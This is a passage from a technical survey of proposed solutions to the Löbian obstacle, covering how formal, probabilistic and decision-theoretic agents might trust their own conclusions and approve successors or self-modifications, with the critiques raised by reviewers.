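In the 2013 paper that described the four failures of self-trust, Weaver lets K mean "assertible" and drops release. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, such as a proof in the informal sense, which need not belong to any particular formal system.

The axioms for K resemble those for truth. A conjunction is assertible if and only if both parts are, a disjunction if and only if at least one part is, and "for all n, φ(n)" if and only if every φ(n) is. If "if φ then ψ" and φ are both assertible, so is ψ. Weaver also adopts a principle called capture, which is stronger than necessitation:

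if φ, then K(φ), for every formula φ.

The justification is constructive. We count something as a proof of φ only if we can recognise it as one, so any proof of φ also shows that φ is assertible. Weaver considers release circular because it would affirm the validity of every proof, including proofs that use release.

The logic is intuitionistic, so excluded middle is not a general law. It does hold for arithmetical sentences, as an extra axiom, so PA keeps its usual theorems. Weaver doesn't assume it in general because proofs may refer to each other so that the validity of each depends on the other, and "φ is assertible" may then have no settled truth value.

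Take a sentence L equivalent to "not K(L)". If L holds, then K(L) fails, but by capture K(L) holds. So the theory proves "not L", which is equivalent to "not not K(L)". In classical logic, K(L) would follow, so L would be assertible. "Not L" is also assertible because it is a theorem, so 0 = 1 would be assertible too. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from "not not K(L)" to K(L).

#### A theory that endorses all its theorems

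Let S be an arithmetical theory that contains PA. Weaver extends it to a theory, here called S_K, by adding the axioms for K and induction for formulas that contain K. One further axiom, the jump axiom, states that all the axioms listed so far are assertible. S_K then proves that everything it proves is assertible:

1. By the jump axiom, every other axiom of S_K is assertible.
2. The jump axiom is itself an axiom, so by capture it is assertible too.
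3. If "if φ then ψ" and φ are assertible, so is ψ. So modus ponens preserves assertibility.
4. By induction on the lines of a proof, every theorem of S_K is assertible.

The conclusion is a single sentence, "for all x, if S_K proves x, then K(x)", which S_K proves about itself. No level of the typed hierarchy can prove the corresponding sentence about itself with a truth predicate in place of K.

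If the theory S_K is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency statement, Con(S_K), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But like PA, it proves that it can prove each instance of that statement. Each instance is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for "for all" so is their generalisation, which gives K(Con(S_K)). We would need release to get from there to Con(S_K).

One could add a weaker form of release, a rule for inferring φ once the theory has proved K(φ). Some of Weaver's other systems have this rule and are consistent. Weaver leaves it out here because the enlarged theory would no longer prove that all its theorems are assertible. If a proof of φ uses the rule k times, it establishes only the statement with K applied k + 1 times to φ, such as K(K(φ)) for one use.

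If S is sound, then for any false arithmetical sentence A, S_K proves none of A, K(A), K(K(A)) and so on. Weaver shows this by rejecting false arithmetical sentences at stage 0 and rejecting K(φ) one stage after φ. No axiom is ever rejected, and modus ponens never leads from unrejected sentences to a rejected one.

Consistency of S is not enough. If S is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", then S_K proves that it can prove 0 = 1, so it proves K(0 = 1). The designers therefore have to know independently that S is sound.

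#### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver adds a "box rule" to these theories, under which K(φ) permits any action that φ permits. This covers all four cases in which a machine knew enough but could not act. A proof that S_K proves φ gives K(φ), which covers the cases of an assistant's report and a proof too long to write out. If S_K proves φ(n) for every n, then every φ(n) is assertible, and so is "for all n, φ(n)". In the last case, the machine knows "φ, or S_K proves φ". Either half gives K(φ), the first by capture.

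Deleting "PA proves" from "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1" produced a falsehood, but the box rule does not allow that deletion, because provability gives assertibility but not the reverse, and "if K(φ), then K(ψ)" does not yield K(if φ then ψ).

Letting a successor act on its own is harder, and Weaver's solution uses an unspecified number, much as parametric polymorphism does. For each agent M_i in the sequence M_1, M_2, M_3, ..., there is a constant κ_i, with the axiom κ_i = κ_(i+1) + 1. K^m(G) is the claim that goal G is assertible, with the assertibility predicate K applied m times. M_i may take an action if it proves that the action leads to K^(κ_i)(G).

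Suppose M_1 knows that M_2 follows this rule and will take some action. Then M_2 has a proof that its action leads to K^(κ_2)(G), so it is assertible that the action leads to K^(κ_2)(G). This assertibility adds one K to the κ_2 already there and gives K^(κ_1)(G), which M_1 needs to activate M_2. Every agent uses the same theory, and there is no last agent.

The constants cannot all name ordinary numbers, since they would then form an infinite descending sequence. The axioms are still consistent, because every finite subset of them is. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and suspects that any solution to the problem as stated would be too.

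The guarantee that no false sentence is assertible covers only ordinary numbers of K's, so K^(κ_1)(G) does not ensure that G happens. The derivation also doesn't require any agent to do more than activate the next one, so it seems to allow the endless postponement seen in the button problem.

#### Adding truth and meaningfulness

Weaver's 2025 system, ATM, brings back a truth predicate that may apply to sentences containing it. It also has a predicate for meaningfulness. If φ is meaningful, its T-sentence is assertible; if not, it is assertible that φ is not true. A compound sentence is meaningful if and only if its parts are, and all sentences that do not refer to truth circularly are meaningful.

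For a liar sentence λ, which states that λ is not true, the system leaves the question of meaning open:

1. If λ is meaningful, its T-sentence is assertible, and so is 0 = 1.
2. If λ is not meaningful, it is assertible that λ is not true. But this is λ itself, and whatever is assertible is meaningful, so λ is meaningful after all.
3. So λ is not not meaningful, from which intuitionistic logic does not conclude that it is meaningful.

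These steps let ATM prove that 0 = 1 is "not not assertible". If 0 = 1 were not assertible, then by step 1 λ would not be meaningful, which contradicts step 3. Weaver reads this result constructively to mean that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible, which is why release is not an axiom. The sentence L yields the same result in S_K. An agent that added the seemingly harmless axiom "0 = 1 is not assertible" would make its theory inconsistent.

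ATM shows that predicates for truth, assertibility and meaningfulness can apply to sentences that contain them without contradiction. But it has no quantifiers, so it cannot express "everything I prove is true" as a sentence. The 2013 theory therefore remains more useful for self-trust.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A different proposal lets K mean "has probability 1". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their agent assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ. P is coherent, meaning that the possible structures for the language can be weighted so that P(φ) is the total weight of those in which φ holds.

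To let the agent reason about itself, we add a symbol Pr to the language, intended to stand for P. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains what it takes for Pr to describe P. The natural condition would be that P(φ) lies between a and b if and only if the agent is certain that Pr(φ) does. No P meets it. For a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1", the condition implies that P(G) is below 1 exactly when P(G) is 1. One direction is enough, however. The reflection condition is

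if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1

for all rational numbers a and b and every sentence φ, including those that contain Pr. The agent then knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's post about the result, illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The agent must assign it a probability of exactly 0.3, because if the probability were higher, the agent would be certain that the sentence is false, and if it were lower, certain that it is true. The agent is certain that this probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but gives only a 30% chance that it is slightly below 0.3.

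The existence proof looks for a fixed point among the coherent functions that assign probability 1 to the axioms of the base theory. It maps each such function P′ to the set of those functions that assign probability 1 to every correct interval statement about P′. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that some P belongs to the set assigned to it.

Montague's theorem explains why the lost precision matters. Let K(φ) mean Pr(φ) = 1. The agent is certain of every instance of release:

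- If P(φ) = 1, the agent is certain of φ, and so of "if K(φ), then φ".
- If P(φ) is below some b that is less than 1, the agent is certain that Pr(φ) < b. It is then certain that K(φ) fails, so it is certain of the conditional again.

Necessitation fails. The agent assigns the sentence G probability 1, so it is also certain that Pr(G) < 1, which is false.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that other formal theories of probability face a similar limit. It starts from a minimal set of axioms for a probability predicate and adds the principle "if certain of φ, then certain of being certain of φ". Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "I am not certain of λ". If the agent is certain of λ, then by the added principle it is certain that it is certain of λ, and so it is certain of not λ. It can't be certain of both, so it is not certain of λ. This proves λ, which makes the agent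 certain of λ, a contradiction.

Another approach leaves some probabilities undetermined. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Kripke's construction, and for some sentences it establishes only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

#### What the loophole costs

The existence proof gives no method for computing P. Even here, the agent cannot be certain of a single sentence expressing its self-trust, because certainty in the reflection condition as a general statement would lead to a contradiction. Yudkowsky's post says that resolving the Löbian obstacle would still require a computable version of the result and a worked example of an agent that modifies itself.

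A commenter on the post describes how self-reference could mislead such an agent. Let H be equivalent to "Pr(H) < 0.1", so that P(H) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if H is false and nothing otherwise, so it should be worth 9, while option B always pays 5. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The reflection condition then implies that Pr(A) is smaller than any positive rational number, and barely constrains how likely H is if the agent chooses A. The agent can consistently believe that H is more likely than not if it chooses A, which makes B look better and confirms its choice.

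The procrastination paradox also returns. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* says that Christiano's logic fails the button test, and that the proof is similar, though not identical, to the one for oracles. Coherence does not prevent such errors, because the weighted structures may contain nonstandard numbers. P can therefore assign probability 1 to some agent pressing the button and, for each ordinary n, probability 0 to agent n pressing it.

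#### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) avoids the problem of computability by using a criterion that computable algorithms can satisfy. It treats probabilities as market prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is not, and the price on day n is the agent's probability for φ on that day. The agent meets this criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits by trading against these prices.

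A logical inductor learns what its own probabilities are, within a margin that shrinks over time. This holds even for paradoxical sentences, such as "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents", with one such sentence for each day n. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying. If the price were clearly above, they would profit by selling. Each trader's purchases must change continuously with the price, so there is a stable price extremely close to 80 cents. As n grows, the prices converge to 80 cents, and no efficient method can find a bias in them.

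Each sentence concerns a price on one day, so the inductor deals with an endless series of liar sentences instead of a single one. Its guarantees concern the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", which makes them a poor basis for approving a successor early on.

### Machines that do not know which program they are

A machine can be certain that what it knows is true if it gives up some knowledge about itself. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies theories in which K is an operator that attaches to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's code. The diagonal lemma therefore cannot produce a sentence equivalent to "not K of this sentence". Such a theory is true if all its theorems hold when K means "this theory proves".

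Release then causes trouble only if the theory also specifies its own code. Suppose the theory includes release for every sentence and, for every φ, the statement that Kφ holds if and only if program e lists φ. The diagonal lemma applies again, because "program e lists φ" is a formula of arithmetic.

1. Let D be equivalent to "program e never lists D".
2. If e lists D, then KD, so D holds by release, and e never lists D. So the theory proves that e never lists D, and therefore it proves D.
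3. If the theory is true, e really does list all its theorems, including D. But D states that e never lists it, so the theory has proved a falsehood.

A truthful machine of this kind therefore cannot know both its own truthfulness and its own code. John Lucas, Hilary Putnam, Roger Penrose and others have given versions of this argument. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it does not know which code. Alexander proved earlier that a machine can know exactly which code it has if it need not know that it is truthful. In both results the knowledge takes the form of infinitely many statements, one for each formula, so the machine has no single sentence of self-trust.

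Alexander extends these results to families of true theories, one for each number i. A partial order determines which theories count as below theory i. If the order has no infinite descent and a program can list it, two kinds of family exist:

| Family | Whose code theory i can state | Whose truth theory i can state |
|---|---|---|
| First | Every theory's, including its own | That of the theories below i |
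| Second | That of the theories below i | Its own and that of the theories below i |

In the second family, each theory also states that every theory has some code.

The first family works like the countdown, since each agent trusts only those below it. In the second, an agent can trust itself but cannot identify itself. Such an agent would find it hard to approve an exact copy of itself, because recognising the copy's code as its own would give it the knowledge that the theorem forbids. A machine that rewrites its own source code would have to read that code without concluding that the code generates everything the machine knows.

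If the order has an infinite descent, both families become impossible once we add a predicate for computable ordinals and some basic facts about it. Without that predicate, families exist for some orders with an infinite descent. Alexander proves this indirectly, without constructing such a family. If there were none, arithmetic plus a truth predicate for arithmetic would be enough to define the set of computably listed orders with no infinite descent, but that set is too complex to define that way. So in this setting too, an endless chain of trust exists only where the theories prove little about the order that indexes them.

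### Trust without a truth predicate

Demski and colleagues avoid Montague's theorem by not using K. Their notion of trust requires only that the agent would not prefer to modify its successor, so the agent never has to prove that the successor's conclusions are true. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An updateless agent pays on heads, because a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses, so before the flip it would have wanted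 to modify itself into one that pays.

A policy assigns an action to each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which change how the agent will respond to other observations. Each policy that involves self-modification has an "effective" policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Both basic theorems assume policy fairness, which means that the agent expects the same utility from any two policies with the same effective policy.

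The first theorem is that, under policy fairness, an agent using UDT 1.1, the version of the theory that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. This follows immediately because the effective policy does equally well.

One objection to this is that there is only one decision, so no agent has to trust another. Another is that making every future choice in one calculation is unrealistic. UDT 1.0 instead chooses each action separately, but the choices may then be badly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that uses UDT 1.1.

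The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called policy coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its actions, judged separately, is at least as good as the actual one. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action:

1. Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers such an action.
2. By policy fairness, the effective version of its policy is equally good overall.
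3. By policy coordination, the effective policy's action after that observation is at least as good. That action is not a self-modification, which contradicts step 1.

The authors are not satisfied with this either, because the agent's trust comes directly from the assumption that it is well coordinated, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". The assumption plays much the same part as release does for a theory, because the agent takes for granted that its own choices are good.

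A third theorem comes closer to the paper's goal. It lets each self-modification change only one response, and assumes the agent knows the rule by which it chooses but not what it will choose. The agent can therefore trust decisions it cannot predict. But the theorem requires the agent to value "I will take the best action" at least as highly as it would if it knew which action that was. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, so it depends on a theory of self-referential probability. The paper suggests Christiano's framework, which brings back approximate self-knowledge, but notes that it is not computationally feasible.

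This kind of trust also guarantees less than soundness does. The first theorem doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be accurate, so even an agent with badly mistaken beliefs would see no reason to modify itself.

### Changes that carry proofs

Some programming languages let a running program change the interpreter that executes it. Such programs are hard to reason about because the meaning of an expression can change partway through. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes allowing these changes only with a proof that they are acceptable. A person, a search procedure or a language model may suggest the change. None of them has to be trusted, because a "gate" checks the proof, ideally with a small, mechanical program.

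In Amin's example, the interpreter runs inside a tower of further interpreters, and a change must preserve the results of programs that already worked. One proposed change lets programs apply a number as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because it has no such proof, since 1 + 2 would become 6.

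Each gate consults a policy stored one level up, and programs can change that policy only through the gate at the next level. As with typed truth predicates, a level's standard of acceptance belongs to the level above. The tower still requires trust, because Amin relies on an independent proof checker, Lean's kernel, which none of these proofs shows to be sound.

As long as the checker stays fixed, a system can make any number of changes without establishing its own soundness. The Löbian obstacle returns only if the system is to replace the checker with one that is equally strong. In Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews*, one reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL work notes that Gödel's theorems do not rule out a sound system that can check proofs in a slightly different logic. The HOL work relies on assumptions about inaccessible cardinals to allow such changes. Another reviewer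 notes that the work formalised a proof system but did not include an executable checker for it. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

### Do agents that do not act on proofs meet the obstacle?

Most AI systems do not look for a proof before they act. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI's papers, and several doubted that the obstacle would affect practical systems. One expected agents to reason heuristically and use logic only when it is useful. Another thought agents could judge their own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use.

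Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* presents Christiano's fuller version of the objection. People trust their own judgements as far as experience supports it, without an axiom that those judgements are correct. They treat their past judgements much like those of wise colleagues, as evidence that new considerations can overturn. An agent that estimates other quantities well should also be able to estimate how much good a successor would do, without needing a special rule that permits building it.

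Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agrees that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not run into similar problems, but does not accept that heuristics avoid the issue. He argues that a heuristic approximating a method that would not work probably won't work well either, and that "diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems".

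Montague's theorem supports Soares on the last point, since K can be any predicate that an agent applies to its own conclusions. But the theorem also requires release for every sentence, and Christiano's agent does not accept release. It treats "I concluded φ" as a reason to believe φ that can be outweighed. So the objection is right that such an agent need not become inconsistent, though the results on probability show that it still faces limits on what it can know about itself.

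Christiano's own example runs into them. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%". If the agent learns that it assigns X a probability of 49%, it changes its mind and believes X. This works if X is about the earlier assignment, which the agent now judges from a later standpoint, just as T_(n+1) applies to sentences about T_n. If X is about the agent's current assignment, believing X makes it false, and the agent has to change its mind again.

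Christiano also doubts that an agent needs to trust a very long series of successors. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than thirteen times as efficient, by which point the earlier design work is obsolete. If a few dozen rewrites are enough, a countdown that starts a few dozen levels up would cover them. Soares replies that MIRI studies the obstacle in the hope of learning why the best available models of abstract reasoning cannot handle reasoning about themselves, not simply because it is unwilling to pick a large number. He thinks the deeper disagreement with the reviewers is about how hard it is to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason.
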